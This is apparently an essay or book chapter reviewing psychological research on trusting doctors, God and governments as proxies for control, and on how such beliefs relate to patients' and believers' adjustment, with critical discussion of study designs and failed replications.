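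Health locus of control is a person's belief about what decides their health. Wallston, Wallston and DeVellis (1978) adapted Rotter's ideas to measure it in *Development of the Multidimensional Health Locus of Control (MHLC) Scales*. Like Levenson's questionnaire, theirs gives separate scores for internal control, powerful others and chance. *A Survey of Breastfeeding Attitudes and Health Locus of Control* reproduces part of a powerful-others statement that attributes recovery from illness to other people, such as doctors and nurses.

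Wallston (1993), in *Frequently Asked Questions*, explains that people usually rate six statements per scale, each from 1 to 6, so scores run from 6 to 36. Another version, for people with a particular illness, scores doctors separately from other people. Because people can score high on more than one scale, Wallston warns researchers against dividing them into "internals" and "externals".

Like Levenson's scales, these don't show whether a person can influence the powerful others. Two patients who credit their doctors with their recovery could both score 30 for powerful others, even if only one of them has proxy control. Her doctor explains three treatments and gives her the one she prefers, while the other patient's doctor decides alone and won't discuss it.

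Wallston, Smith and colleagues (1983) came closer to this distinction in *Expectancies about Control Over Health*. In four studies of adults, they compared people's beliefs about who controls their health with how much control they wanted over their health care. But patients can want a say in their treatment without having one, so this comparison doesn't measure proxy control either.

### Breast cancer

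For *Attributions, Beliefs About Control, and Adjustment to Breast Cancer* (1984), Taylor, Lichtman and Wood interviewed 78 women from a private cancer practice in Los Angeles, typically about two years after surgery. The women rated how much control they had over the course of their cancer, including whether it came back, and separately rated how much control someone or something else had. About two thirds thought that others had some or a lot of control, and most of these women meant their doctor or treatment.

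The researchers called the belief that others had control "vicarious control", but it was closer to proxy efficacy because it did not require the women to submit to their doctors or share in their power.

To measure adjustment, the researchers combined ratings by the doctor and the interviewer with the women's own reports of their distress, mood and well-being. The table shows average adjustment in standard deviations, and higher numbers mean better adjustment.

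| Belief about own control | Others have more control | Others have less control |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Low | −0.13 | −0.62 |

Among women who believed in their own control, those who believed more in others' control were better adjusted by 0.60 standard deviations. Among women who didn't, the difference was 0.49. Women who believed in their own control were also better adjusted, and there was no sign that either belief weakened the other's association with adjustment. Accounting for prognosis and education did not change these results.

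Earlier laboratory research suggested that people feel more in control when they act for themselves. Taylor and colleagues point out that in those experiments the participant could do the task as well as anyone else. A cancer patient can't do her doctor's job, so she has more reason to find the doctor's control reassuring.

The women did not always separate their own control from their doctor's. Of those who thought they had control, 46% said they got it by following their treatment. Belief in their own control was as closely related to adjustment among these women as among those who relied on their own direct efforts. A woman who relies on a doctor to choose her medicine still does part of the work herself by taking it on schedule.

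Most of these women had good reason to trust their doctors. Only seven had cancer that had spread to distant parts of the body when they were interviewed, and the researchers had excluded patients who were too ill to take part. The study therefore doesn't show whether trust helps patients whose doctors can't do much for them.

### AIDS and arthritis

Doctors could do much less about AIDS when Reed, Taylor and Kemeny (1993) studied 24 men in Los Angeles for *Perceived Control and Psychological Adjustment in Gay Men With AIDS*. Medicines could slow the disease and treat some of the infections it allowed, but not cure it. The men had been diagnosed an average of 18 months earlier. They rated how much control they and others had over their daily symptoms, the course of their illness and their medical care. The researchers compared these ratings with a measure of adjustment that included mood,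 hopelessness and self-esteem.

| What the rating concerned | Correlation of own control with adjustment | Correlation of others' control with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Daily symptoms | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Course of the illness | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Medical care and treatment | 0.11 | −0.59 |

Unlike the women with breast cancer, men who thought others controlled the course of their illness or their treatment were less well adjusted. The correlations were stronger among the 11 men in poorer health (−0.65 and −0.67) than among the 13 in better health (−0.34 and −0.51), where they were not statistically reliable. All four figures are rough because there were so few men.

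The obvious explanation is that believing in a doctor's control is comforting only if the doctor can control the disease. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Reed and colleagues suggest that men may find it harder than women to depend on someone else. They cite an earlier study of men with advanced heart disease, who were more distressed if their wives had learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation. This is weak evidence, because the training may also have distressed the men by reminding them that their hearts could stop.

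AIDS patients also had particular reasons to distrust doctors. Early in the epidemic, the medical profession had treated the disease as unimportant, and some doctors were still openly hostile to people who had it. Many of the men were well informed and described having to teach their doctors about new treatments. It must have been alarming to think that the person deciding their treatment knew less about it than they did.

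The study also does not clearly count against proxy control. Nineteen of the 24 men said they had very much or complete control over their medical care. They mainly described being well informed, working with their doctors and making the final decisions. One compared his doctor to his accountant, because he paid both for professional opinions and then decided for himself. By Bandura's definition, this man was using a proxy, but the study recorded his control as personal. The men who rated others' control highly may have been unhappy because they had less influence over their doctors, rather than because they needed them.

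This reading has a problem too, because the men's ratings of their own control over their care had almost no relation to their adjustment, perhaps because most of the ratings were high and so varied little. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask patients separately how much their doctor can do and how far the doctor responds to their wishes.

Research on rheumatoid arthritis gives better evidence that severity matters. Reed and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Affleck and others, in which patients with milder symptoms were in a better mood if they believed that other people could control the disease. Among patients with severe symptoms, the same belief was associated with a worse mood. All the patients had the same disease, and the sample included men and women, so the history of AIDS or an all-male sample can't easily explain the reversal.

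Research on cancer patients that Taylor and others published in 1991 also supports the explanation based on gender. Belief in others' control went with good adjustment almost only among women. But prognosis mattered even more. Patients with a poor prognosis or advanced disease were less well adjusted if they thought someone else could control the disease.

Very ill people do not necessarily do better by relying on themselves instead. The arthritis patients with severe symptoms were also less well adjusted if they believed they could personally control the course of the disease. In a 1984 paper, Burish and others argued that such beliefs can harm chronically ill patients, who feel helpless when their efforts fail. The sicker men with AIDS did not show this pattern. Reed and colleagues think this was because AIDS was so unpredictable that a man could go on hoping to influence it, whereas arthritis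 tends to follow a steadier course.

### The average across many studies

*Relationship of health locus of control with specific health behaviours* (Cheng, Cheung and Lo, 2016), the largest summary of this research, combined 76 samples (76,580 people) on health behaviour and 95 samples (12,068 people) on how people judged their own health. Belief in powerful others had no reliable relation to exercise, diet or smoking, and was associated with very slightly less drinking (*r* = −0.05). It also had almost no relation to mental quality of life (*r* = −0.02).

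People who believed more strongly in powerful others reported somewhat poorer physical quality of life and more depression and anxiety, but these relations were weak. Across all the measures of how people judged their health, no average correlation with belief in powerful others or in chance was stronger than 0.21, which would account for about 4% of the variance.

An average close to zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. If trusting doctors had a correlation of 0.3 with well-being in half the studies and −0.3 in the other half, the average would be zero, though the belief would be related to well-being in every study. Cheng and colleagues found considerable differences between studies. They examined whether gender, age and national culture explained those differences, but they did not examine how well doctors could treat the patients' illnesses, which the research on cancer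 and arthritis suggests is important.

The relation between health beliefs and quality of life did vary with how individualist a country was and how readily its people accepted hierarchy. The researchers had expected people in more hierarchical countries to be less distressed by the thought of someone powerful controlling their health, since they are more likely to see that power as legitimate.

Studies of particular patients also suggest that trust can lead to different behaviour in different groups. In *Health-Related Behavior, Profile of Health Locus of Control and Acceptance of Illness*, people with chronic diseases who believed more in powerful others also reported more healthy behaviour (*r* = 0.49). *Health Locus of Control and Physical Activity in Liver Transplant Recipients* reports that among the less active patients, stronger belief in doctors' control went with even less activity.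 These patients had great faith in their doctors, typically scoring about 17 out of 18.

A patient who trusts her doctor may follow advice to exercise, or she may skip exercise because she assumes the doctor will take care of her health. Which she does probably depends partly on what the doctor asks her to do. The heart patients whose staff taught them to plan their own exercise could trust the staff without leaving everything to them.

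### Sicker people may rely on doctors more

All these correlations might arise because illness changes what people believe. A man whose health worsens sees his doctors more often, has less success looking after himself and feels more depressed. He may conclude that doctors control his health, but that belief need not have caused his depression. *Multiple sclerosis*, a study of locus of control and quality of life at different levels of disability, notes that people with chronic illness may stop seeing the results that had supported their belief in their own control.

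Wallston likewise says the scores measure beliefs, which experience can change, rather than personality. He recommends that researchers who follow patients over time measure the patients' beliefs more than once.

*The Style of Coping with Stress, the Health-Related Locus of Control* found that chronically ill people believed less strongly than healthy people that their health depends on themselves. Illness may have weakened this belief, but people who hold it may also take better care of their health and so be less likely to become ill.

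Belief in doctors was associated with better adjustment in the breast cancer study. Severity of illness can't easily explain this, because if sicker women had relied more on doctors and felt worse, belief in doctors should have been associated with poorer adjustment. It is more likely that women who were doing well gave their doctors the credit. Adjusting for prognosis partly addresses this problem, but a cheerful woman may think well of both her doctor and her prospects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether belief in control improves adjustment or results from it.

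In the AIDS study, the men's ratings of their own health were not reliably related to how much control they thought others had over their treatment. Accounting for health did not remove the link between this belief and poor adjustment. The researchers had also measured the men's adjustment about eight months before the interview. After they accounted for that earlier measure, belief that others controlled treatment was still associated with poorer adjustment (a partial correlation of −0.52). Men who held this belief had tended to get worse psychologically over those months. But the researchers asked about control only at the end, so the men may have become distressed first and then started to feel that others controlled their treatment.

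In one of the samples that Taylor and others described in 1991, people at high risk of sudden cardiac death who felt more in control were better adjusted later. The results did not fit a model in which adjustment predicted later feelings of control. This supports the view that feeling in control helps people cope, but it does not show that trusting a doctor does.

### Matching the patient to the treatment

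Kidney disease allows a different test because patients can receive similar treatment with very different amounts of help. When the kidneys fail, dialysis removes waste and excess fluid from the blood. In a clinic, nurses or technicians connect patients to a machine for about four hours, three times a week, and let patients do little themselves. At home, patients can run their own machines or use another method, draining and replacing fluid in the abdomen themselves.

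Christensen and his colleagues predicted that patients would do best when their usual way of coping matched what their treatment required. In two studies reviewed in *Psychological Factors in End-Stage Renal Disease* (Christensen and Ehlers, 2002), patients who coped actively followed their treatment rules better when they treated themselves at home. Patients who were less active, or who preferred to avoid thinking about stressful things, did better when staff treated them in a clinic.

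A third study followed 69 patients from an early stage of kidney disease, before they had symptoms. The researchers measured how much patients wanted information, watched for threats and believed that their health depended on themselves. About two years later, they assessed how well the patients who had started dialysis kept to their fluid limits. They judged this mainly by how much weight patients gained between sessions, since failing kidneys can't remove the extra fluid.

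More vigilant patients kept to the limits better than less vigilant ones if they treated themselves at home, but worse if they were treated in clinics. The researchers had measured vigilance before the patients' kidneys failed, so neither dialysis nor the way staff behaved could have caused it. However, patients' and doctors' preferences influence who receives which treatment, so vigilant patients in clinics may have been unusual in some other way. For example, they may have wanted home treatment but been unable to manage it.

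The combined measure also included belief in one's own control but not belief in doctors. The study therefore suggests that people who like to manage things do badly when they can't. It does not directly show that people who trust doctors do well in their care.

A patient's need for help can also change. Eitel and others found that among severely ill patients, those treating themselves at home were more depressed than those whom staff treated in clinics. They suggest that control over treatment had become a burden to the home patients and their families. Miller's participants had a similar problem when they kept control of a difficult task and had to do all the work themselves. A patient might do well to run her own dialysis for several years and then let staff take over when she becomes too ill.

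A patient might also keep some decisions and hand over others. Reed and colleagues cite research suggesting that many patients want their doctors to make the medical choices, but studies have not always separated choosing an outcome from choosing how to reach it. A patient may have no opinion on which drug to take but a firm view on whether she would accept constant nausea for a few more months of life. If the doctor asks her about that before choosing the drug, she still makes the decision that depends on what she wants, while leaving him the one he knows more about.

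### When treatment fails

Even a very good doctor will fail some patients. Christensen and Ehlers cite figures from 1999 in which 10–15% of kidneys transplanted from deceased donors failed within a year. A patient offered those odds could sensibly trust her surgeon and still lose the new kidney.

Christensen and others studied 96 people on dialysis, some of whom had lost a transplant. Believing they could control their own health was associated with less depression in patients who had not lost a transplant, but more depression in those who had. The pattern was similar for the belief that doctors and other health workers could influence the outcome. Patients who still believed this after losing a transplant may have felt let down, because it implied that someone could have saved the kidney.

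This is only one study, and patients described their beliefs after the transplant had failed, so it can't show whether those who had trusted their doctors most beforehand were the most depressed afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to measure trust before the operation and follow patients whether their transplants succeeded or failed.

The breast cancer study gives another reason to expect that people can be hurt when someone they trusted lets them down. Women who blamed another person for their cancer were less well adjusted (*r* = −0.29), and the relation was only slightly weaker after adjusting for prognosis. Some were angry with a doctor who they thought had failed to give the right treatment in time. These women may have been right about their doctors, or their distress may have led them to look for someone to blame.

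But a patient who responds to a failure by distrusting all doctors can be worse off. In a 1997 study, Christensen and others found that more hostile and mistrustful dialysis patients were worse at controlling their phosphorus levels, which requires a restricted diet and regular medicine. The problem was greatest among those who doubted that health workers' actions or advice made any difference. The researchers did not find this for limits on fluids, so mistrust may not affect every part of treatment. Still, a woman who has lost a transplanted kidney usually goes back to dialysis, and her doctors can keep her alive that way even though they couldn't save the kidney.

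## Relying on God

A dialysis patient can watch the nurse connect her to the machine, and she soon feels the difference if she misses a session. If she also prays for her health and feels better, she can't tell whether God did anything. She is still treating God as a proxy, because she is asking for help from someone she believes can give it. Relying on God in this way can affect a believer's mood and behaviour whether or not God exists.

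A believer can observe the request and usually the result, but not the proxy's action in between. For example, a woman who prays before job interviews might have a 0.5 chance of getting the job, compared with 0.4 if she didn't pray (ΔP = 0.1). She may credit God for the difference, while an atheist credits the calming effect of prayer, and the figures fit both explanations.

A god's failures are harder to recognise than a mechanic's. A car that still won't start hasn't been fixed, but a believer whose prayer seems to go unanswered can think that God refused for her own good, will answer later or has already answered in some other way. Trust in God can therefore survive results that would make people look for another mechanic or doctor.

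### Who solves the problem

In 1988, the psychologist Kenneth Pargament and his colleagues divided religious people's ways of dealing with problems into three styles. *Religion and the Problem-Solving Process* describes the questionnaire they developed and gave to 197 church members. A woman who hears that her employer may cut jobs could respond in any of the three styles. In the self-directing style, she thinks God has given her the freedom to run her own life, so she looks for another job without asking for his help. In the deferring style, she waits for God to provide a solution. In the collaborative style, she prays for guidance and sends out applications, and thinks of the search as something she and God are doing together.

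People rate how often statements about three styles of religious problem-solving describe them. A self-directing statement describes making sense of a rough time without relying on God. A deferring one describes letting God decide how to deal with a problem instead of looking for the right solution oneself, and a collaborative one describes working with God as partners. Fruchter (2018) explains in *Religious Problem-Solving as Pragmatic Theology* that the styles differ in how they treat responsibility, power and the search for meaning. Deferring believers give God both the power and the responsibility, while collaborative believers share both with God.

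Pargament and his colleagues found that the collaborative style was associated with greater competence and the deferring style with less. This fits Bandura's view that people who leave problems to a proxy miss the chance to build their own skills. A collaborative believer still writes the applications, so she gets the practice even if God contributes nothing. But the researchers questioned people only once, so people who already felt incapable may have been more likely to defer. That would fit the researchers' description of deferring as part of a religion that answers questions people are less able to resolve themselves.

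Later results for deferring are mixed. *Religious Problem Solving Styles within an American Religious Ideological Surround* (2023) compared 309 mostly Christian American students with an earlier Iranian sample. In both countries, the collaborative style was associated with better psychological adjustment and stronger religious commitment, while the self-directing style was associated with poorer adjustment and weaker commitment. Deferring had ambiguous implications in both countries, though in different ways. Acting alone may not be the reason for self-direction's poor result. A student can score high on that scale because she has little to do with God, and she may also lack the friends and support that others find at church.

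Deferring to God should do the least harm when a person can't change the outcome. If the woman's employer has already decided to close the factory, she loses nothing by leaving the closure to God, and she may be spared months of worry. But she still needs another job, and she could lose income by waiting for God to find one. In most misfortunes, people can't change what has happened but can change some of what follows. The collaborative style is safer for someone who can't tell what she can change, because she keeps trying.

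### Working with God in later life

Old age often reduces people's control over their lives, so researchers have asked whether older people can make up for this through God. Neal Krause, who studies religion and ageing, uses the term "God-mediated control", which *God-Mediated Control and Optimism* defines as the belief that people can overcome problems and reach important goals by working with God. This is close to the collaborative style. In a 2005 study, Krause found that older Americans who held this belief more strongly were more satisfied with life, more optimistic and less anxious about death.

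That study compared people at one time, but Krause also had data from surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. *God-Mediated Control and Change in Self-Rated Health* used such data and reported that people who went to church more often had a stronger sense of God-mediated control. People with a stronger sense of this control found more meaning in life and were more optimistic, and people with more meaning and optimism rated their health more favourably over time. Following people over time makes it less likely that good health simply produced the belief. However, the study relied on people's own ratings, and optimistic people may describe the same aches more favourably.

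God-mediated control may also help after misfortune. Upenieks and Ford-Robertson (2021), in *Give Thanks in All Circumstances?*, studied 1,005 older American Christians, some of whom had been ill or lost someone close to them. After such events, those who felt more grateful to God tended to rate their physical health better, and a stronger sense of God-mediated control partly accounted for this.

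*Trajectories of late-life change in God-mediated control* followed older Black and White Americans through four surveys over seven years. Their sense of God-mediated control generally increased with age, but among White participants it rose in the highly religious and fell in the less religious. Black participants began with a stronger sense of it, which increased among those with little personal control. Only Black participants, then, showed the pattern one would expect if people turned to God to make up for control they lacked.

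*Social involvement in religious institutions and god-mediated control beliefs*, another longitudinal study of older people, found that attending services and getting spiritual support from fellow church members both tended to sustain belief in God-mediated control. This makes it hard to separate the effect of relying on God from that of having a congregation, whose members can also act as proxies, for example by driving someone to the doctor. Oates and Goode, in *Racial Differences in Effects of Religiosity and Mastery on Psychological Distress*, found that religiosity was particularly beneficial to Black Americans' emotional well-being, but that taking part in public worship mattered considerably more than private devotion or feeling religious.

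### Believing that God decides

The sociologist Scott Schieman and his colleagues study what they call the "sense of divine control", the belief that God decides the course of one's life. This belief implies less about what the believer does than God-mediated control does. Someone who thinks that God decides everything can see her own efforts as part of his plan or as pointless.

Whether believing in a powerful God lowers people's sense of control may depend on how devoted they are. In Schieman's survey of 1,800 Americans, described in Newswise's *Religious Beliefs and Devotion Linked to Sense of Personal Control*, people who believed in a powerful, influential God but seldom prayed or attended services felt less control over their own lives. More devoted believers did not. A person who prays every day has something to do about God's control, while someone who believes in it but never prays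 may feel that a stranger is running her life. The survey can't rule out that people who already feel capable find it easier to keep up religious habits.

Belief in divine control may also make personal control matter less. Schieman, Bierman and Upenieks analysed a 2005 survey of 1,791 Americans in *The Powerful Other* (2018). Overall, the relation between personal control and depression was curved, so depression did not always fall steadily as control rose. This curve appeared mainly among people with little belief in divine control. Among stronger believers, depression was unrelated to personal control. This result fits the idea that believers have a second source of security, though the survey questioned people only once.

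Upenieks, Schieman and Bierman (2022) compared surveys of the same American workers from 2005 and 2007. Workers whose jobs became less secure or whose finances worsened tended to become more depressed. The increase was smaller among those whose belief in divine control had grown over the same period, and larger among those whose belief had weakened. Both differences were greater among less educated workers, who may have had fewer other ways to protect themselves. Because belief and depression changed between the same two surveys, the researchers can't tell which changed first, and depression may have weakened workers' belief rather than the other way around.

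Education is also linked to belief in divine control. In *Socioeconomic Status and Beliefs about God's Influence in Everyday Life*, Schieman found that Americans of higher socioeconomic status, which includes education and income, held this belief less, though the difference depended on how involved they were in religion. *Religious Activities and Changes in the Sense of Divine Control* (2007), a longitudinal study of people aged 65 and over in and around Washington, DC, also found that the effects of prayer and church attendance on this belief depended on race and socioeconomic status.

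The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test because no individual could stop it. In *Psychological wellbeing and belief in divine control during the third Covid-19 lockdown*, Village and Francis (2026) analysed survey answers from 3,430 American Episcopalians in the summer of 2021. Those who believed more strongly that God was in control reported more favourable changes since before the pandemic in both positive feelings, such as happiness, and negative ones, such as anxiety. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for age, personality, conservatism and other differences.

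The study asked participants about change but did not follow them over time. Cheerful people may remember the past year more kindly and also find it easier to believe that God was in charge. About 78% of participants were in their sixties or older and a quarter were clergy, so many of them had both a settled faith and a religious community. Answers to the four questions about divine control were not very consistent with one another (reliability 0.60). Still, the researchers had found some evidence of the same pattern among 1,841 Anglicans in England, so it is probably not limited to one church.

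Wallston's scales of health beliefs originally had no score for God, so a patient who thought God would decide whether she recovered had no good way to say so. Wallston and colleagues (1999) introduced the God Locus of Health Control scale in *Does God determine your health?* They thought researchers had paid less attention to outside sources of control partly for lack of good measures of particular ones. According to the Vanderbilt University School of Nursing's *Multidimensional Health Locus of Control (MHLC) Scales*, the scale has six statements and two versions, one about health in general and one about changes in a particular medical condition.

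In patients with rheumatoid arthritis or systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage organs, belief in God's control was distinct from belief in doctors' control, so a patient can score high on both. But patients with the same score for belief in God's control may make different decisions about treatment. A patient who thinks God works through her surgeon may be as willing as anyone to have an operation, while one who thinks God will heal her without surgery may refuse it.

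### Effort and risk

If people expect a proxy to deal with something, they may put less work into it themselves. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tested this by reminding people of God. Medical Xpress' *Belief in god cuts two ways, study finds* (2011) describes their six experiments, with 353 college students in total. In one, engineering students made sentences from sets of words, which for some students included words such as "divine". They then had five minutes to form as many words as possible from a set of letters, a task they were told could help predict their success as engineers. Students reminded of God found fewer words than the rest, but only if they thought outside forces might influence their careers.

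However, thinking about God seemed to help people resist temptation. Participants who cared about healthy eating ate fewer cookies after reading a passage about God than after reading about something else. The researchers explain the two results by two common beliefs about God: that he is all-powerful, so he may decide whether people succeed, and that he is all-knowing, so he will notice if they give in. They found that reminders of God made people more willing to resist temptation only if they believed that such a being watches over them and notices misbehaviour.

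Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Laurin as saying that the effects appeared even in atheists, because everyone knows what the idea of God means. That is surprising if people work less because they expect help, since an atheist who finds fewer words after reading "divine" presumably doesn't expect God to take care of her career. She might have been thinking about outside forces in general, or the reminder might have affected her in some other way. The experiments were also small, averaging about 59 students each, so they give only a rough idea of the size of any effect.

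Kupor, Laurin and Levav proposed that people take more risks when they think of God, because they expect him to protect them. *Anticipating divine protection?* (2015) reports eight studies. In the first, 61 adults rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do various risky things. Those who had unscrambled sentences containing religious words averaged 2.61, and the others 2.32. In another, the researchers placed advertisements on a social network. People clicked more often on an advertisement for skydiving when it mentioned God, and less often on one about how to bribe, but mentioning God made no reliable difference to one for video games. The researchers think people expect God's protection only when they aren't doing anything immoral.

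These results have not held up well. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* repeated the first two studies with 1,104 people. People reminded of God were slightly more willing to take risks in one study (*d* = 0.14) and slightly less willing in the other (*d* = −0.11). Neither difference was statistically reliable, and participants who believed in God responded no differently from those who didn't. When the researchers combined their data with the original results, the evidence favoured no effect over a standard alternative by about 11 to 1. *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists this attempt and one other, both of which failed. Another FORRT entry, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, records that this related claim has also failed to replicate.

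A more direct test had a different result. York University (2023) describes research by Cindel White, Chloe Dean and Laurin on American Christians, who mostly believe in a God who protects them. They were more willing to take morally neutral risks, such as mountain climbing or moving for a new job, when they thought about God as a benevolent protector. Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking* reports 631 participants. This result is compatible with the failed replications, because unscrambling a few religious words is very different from thinking about a protective God. But it comes from a survey, and people may not take the risks they say they would.

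Subtle reminders of God probably have little or no effect on people's willingness to take risks, while consciously counting on his protection may make believers bolder. That boldness can help someone who has been too timid to apply for a better job, but it endangers a climber who leaves her rope at home, unless the protection is real. Laurin's studies of effort used reminders similar to those that failed in the risk studies, so their results also need larger replications before anyone relies on them.

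### When help does not come

Kupor, Laurin and Levav's last study looked at disappointment with God. Participants pumped up a virtual balloon, earning money with each pump but losing it all if the balloon burst. The researchers had secretly set it to burst after the second pump. Afterwards, people who had read about God before playing felt less positive towards him (4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7) than people who had read about something else (5.09). Reading about dentists made no difference to how people felt about their dentist. The researchers conclude that the people who read about God had expected protection and felt let down. The large replications did not repeat this study, but given the replication results for the other studies, it is weak evidence.

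After a real misfortune, many believers keep their faith that God is in control but change their minds about what he was trying to do. Pargament, Ensing and colleagues (1990) describe a 1977 study by Bulman and Wortman of 29 people paralysed in accidents. When asked "Why me?", they most often gave religious answers and saw the accident as part of God's will for them. Rothbaum and his colleagues would call this interpretive control, because it gives the accident a meaning. It also protects trust in the proxy, because if God meant the accident to happen, he did not fail to prevent it.

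Believing in divine control may help people find something positive in events after a trauma. *Kept in His Care* found that people who had been through more traumatic events in the past year were less inclined to do this, but the difference was smaller among those who believed more strongly that God controlled their lives. The data came from one survey, so it is also possible that people who are good at finding a bright side find it easier to believe in such a God.

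Not every reinterpretation is comforting. *The Brief RCOPE*, a 14-item questionnaire on how people use religion to cope with serious stress, separates positive from negative religious coping. An ill person might cope positively by looking for a lesson from God in her illness, or negatively by wondering whether God is punishing or abandoning her. When Pargament and others tested a longer version in 2000, people who saw a kind purpose in events were better adjusted. People were less well adjusted if they saw a punishment or decided that God's power was more limited than they had thought. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 49 studies, Ano and Vasconcelles found that positive religious coping correlated with better adjustment (*r* = 0.33) and negative religious coping with more distress (*r* = 0.22).

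Other people get angry at God. About two thirds of Americans in one large survey said they sometimes did, according to *Anger Toward God as a Spiritual Struggle* (Exline, 2013). When people think about a particular misfortune, such as a bereavement or serious illness, about half report some negative feelings towards him. *Anger toward God* (2011), which reports five studies, found that people got angry with God for much the same reasons they get angry with each other. They held him responsible for severe harm, thought he had been cruel, saw themselves as victims or could find no meaning in what had happened. Even some atheists and agnostics reported anger involving God, for example when they recalled past experiences.

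Case Western Reserve University describes a survey of 147 people whose relatives were receiving hospice care at home. More than four in ten felt some anger with God, mainly because they had to watch a relative in great pain. Less religious people reported more anger. Devout people may have more practice at explaining suffering, or be less willing to admit that they are angry. If anger comes from disappointed trust, we would expect the opposite pattern, since the most devout should expect the most from God.

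Anger usually doesn't end a person's relationship with God, and people often have positive feelings towards God at the same time. Exline told HealthDay that most anger passes quickly (*Anger at God common during times of crisis, study finds*). It seems to do more harm when it lasts. The last study in *Anger toward God* followed cancer survivors for a year and found that anger went with poorer adjustment, particularly if it remained unresolved. Pargament and others followed elderly hospital patients for two years and found that those with lasting spiritual struggles became more depressed and less independent. Sicker patients may have had more reason to struggle, so the struggles may not have caused all of this decline.

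Some people become less sure that anyone is there to help. *Death Anxiety, Religious Doubt, and Depressive Symptoms across Race in Older Adults* found that religious doubt partly accounted for the relation between fear of death and symptoms of depression in older American Christians. The workers whose belief in divine control weakened as their finances worsened also became more depressed than others under the same strain. Someone who believes in only one God has no second proxy of the same kind to turn to, whereas a patient who loses faith in her surgeon can look for another.

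### God's kindness and one's influence over him

People who get comfort from God may believe that he does what they ask, or that he will look after them regardless of what they ask. In the second case they are like the woman with the generous benefactor, who had excellent prospects but no control. If believing in God's kindness is enough to comfort them, the benefit of relying on God has little to do with proxy control as Bandura defines it.

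The pandemic study supports this view. One of the four statements in its scale was that God could stop the pandemic at any point "whatever we do". The English survey also included a statement that God's power to save people depended on human cooperation, but it did not fit with the others, so it was not part of the score. Village and Francis conclude that people who scored high thought of God as acting independently of humans. Those people felt better, even though they believed in a power that didn't depend on them. The scale did not measure whether people thought God was kind, but the church members who took comfort from his control presumably did.

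Studies of prayer also support this. Baptist Standard's *Older people who feel close to God more likely to have sense of well-being* describes research by Blake Kent and Matt Bradshaw on optimism, self-esteem and contentment. People who felt secure in their relationship with God had greater well-being the more they prayed, but those who felt distant from him did not get the same benefit. If making requests were what comforted people, frequent prayer should have helped both groups. *Religion and Satisfaction with Life in Polish Seniors* cites research by Lawler-Row in which feeling forgiven by God fully accounted for the relation between older people's religious practice and their sense of ageing successfully. Believers receive this forgiveness from God, and it does not change their health or finances.

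However, trust in God doesn't have the same effect on everyone. In *Trust in God and psychological distress*, a survey of 1,535 middle-aged and older adults, trust was associated with less fear of death and fewer symptoms of depression among conservative Christians than among moderate or liberal ones. Conservative Christians may have more definite ideas about what God will do for them, such as giving them eternal life.

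*Attachment to God, Images of God, and Psychological Distress* (Bradshaw, Ellison and Marcum, 2010) provides the strongest evidence that seeing God as kind is not enough. The researchers analysed answers from 1,041 American Presbyterians, who rated how loving, approving and forgiving God was and separately described their relationship with him. Those with a secure relationship were less distressed, and those who found God inconsistent were more distressed. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, people who saw God as more loving were no less distressed than those who saw him as less loving.

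A believer may therefore need to feel that God's love reaches her in particular. The questions about a secure relationship covered whether God was interested in the believer's problems, knew when she needed support and was generally responsive to her. Those about an inconsistent relationship included whether he seemed responsive at some times and not at others. Responsiveness is close to influence, since a responsive God's actions depend partly on what people need or ask. But someone can seem responsive because he listens, even if he then does what he would have done anyway. The adjustment may also have hidden some of the effect of seeing God as kind, because people who think God is loving probably find it easier to feel secure with him.

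Believing that God is kind doesn't seem to be enough either, since the people who decided that his powers were limited coped less well. Believers most likely take comfort from thinking that God cares about them personally and is able to help. They may not need to think they can change his mind. None of these studies separately measured the beliefs that God is kind, that he is able to help and that he acts differently because people pray, so the third belief could matter more than it appears to.

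## Believing that a government or leader is in charge

Compensatory control theory offers a reason people might take comfort from a power they can't influence. According to the theory, people mainly need to see the world as orderly, and controlling events themselves is only one way to do that. When they lose personal control, they can believe more strongly in an outside power, such as a god or a government, that keeps events from being random.

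Suppose a man who has always worked hard loses his job because his employer goes bankrupt. His effort made no difference, so he feels less in control of his life. He now fears that anything could happen to anyone. He then becomes more convinced that the government has the economy under control. If the theory is right, the world seems orderly to him again and he feels calmer, though he still has no job.

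A person can be comforted by thinking that someone is running things, even if his requests to the government have a ΔP of zero, meaning that they don't change his chances of getting what he asks for. Like the tenant with the October boiler, he has no influence but thinks he knows what to expect. If he got a place on a training scheme by writing to a minister, that would be proxy control. In vicarious control, people feel powerful themselves, but he doesn't need to.

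In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* compares having enough perceived order to having a full glass. Personal control and outside control both help to fill it, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Noordewier and Rutjens (2020), in *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*, reasoned that if this is right, losing control should bother people more if they particularly like order. They asked 161 students in Leiden to describe an event they had no control over. Students with a stronger need for structure rated their lack of control as more important and more unpleasant. Two people who read the descriptions without knowing the hypothesis saw no such difference, so these students probably hadn't just recalled worse events. This supports the idea that order is part of what people miss when they lose control, but it doesn't show that they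 turn to an outside power to get it back.

*Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, a 2015 review by Landau, Kay and Whitson, lists three other ways people can respond to a lack of control besides believing that a government or leader is in charge. They can try to strengthen their own ability to act, look for clear links between actions and outcomes, or prefer simple and consistent interpretations of things unrelated to their problem. They may even prefer a clear interpretation when it is unwelcome, such as a pessimistic view of their health.

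It is unclear whether the outside power has to be kind. The review describes people turning to systems they think act on their behalf. But if people only need order, a government with a careful plan to ruin them should meet that need as well as one with a plan to help them.

### God and government as substitutes

Aaron Kay and his colleagues introduced the theory in *God and the Government* (2008), which reports five studies. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) describes the first in detail. Kay's team asked participants to write about a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none. The team chose pleasant events so that bad memories could not explain the results. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how feasible it was that God or some other nonhuman entity at least partly controls events in the universe, and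 to what extent events follow such a being's plan.

People who had recalled having no control believed more strongly in a controlling God. When the questions described God as a creator instead, the memory made no difference. This suggests that people wanted a God who is in control, not just any comforting religious idea.

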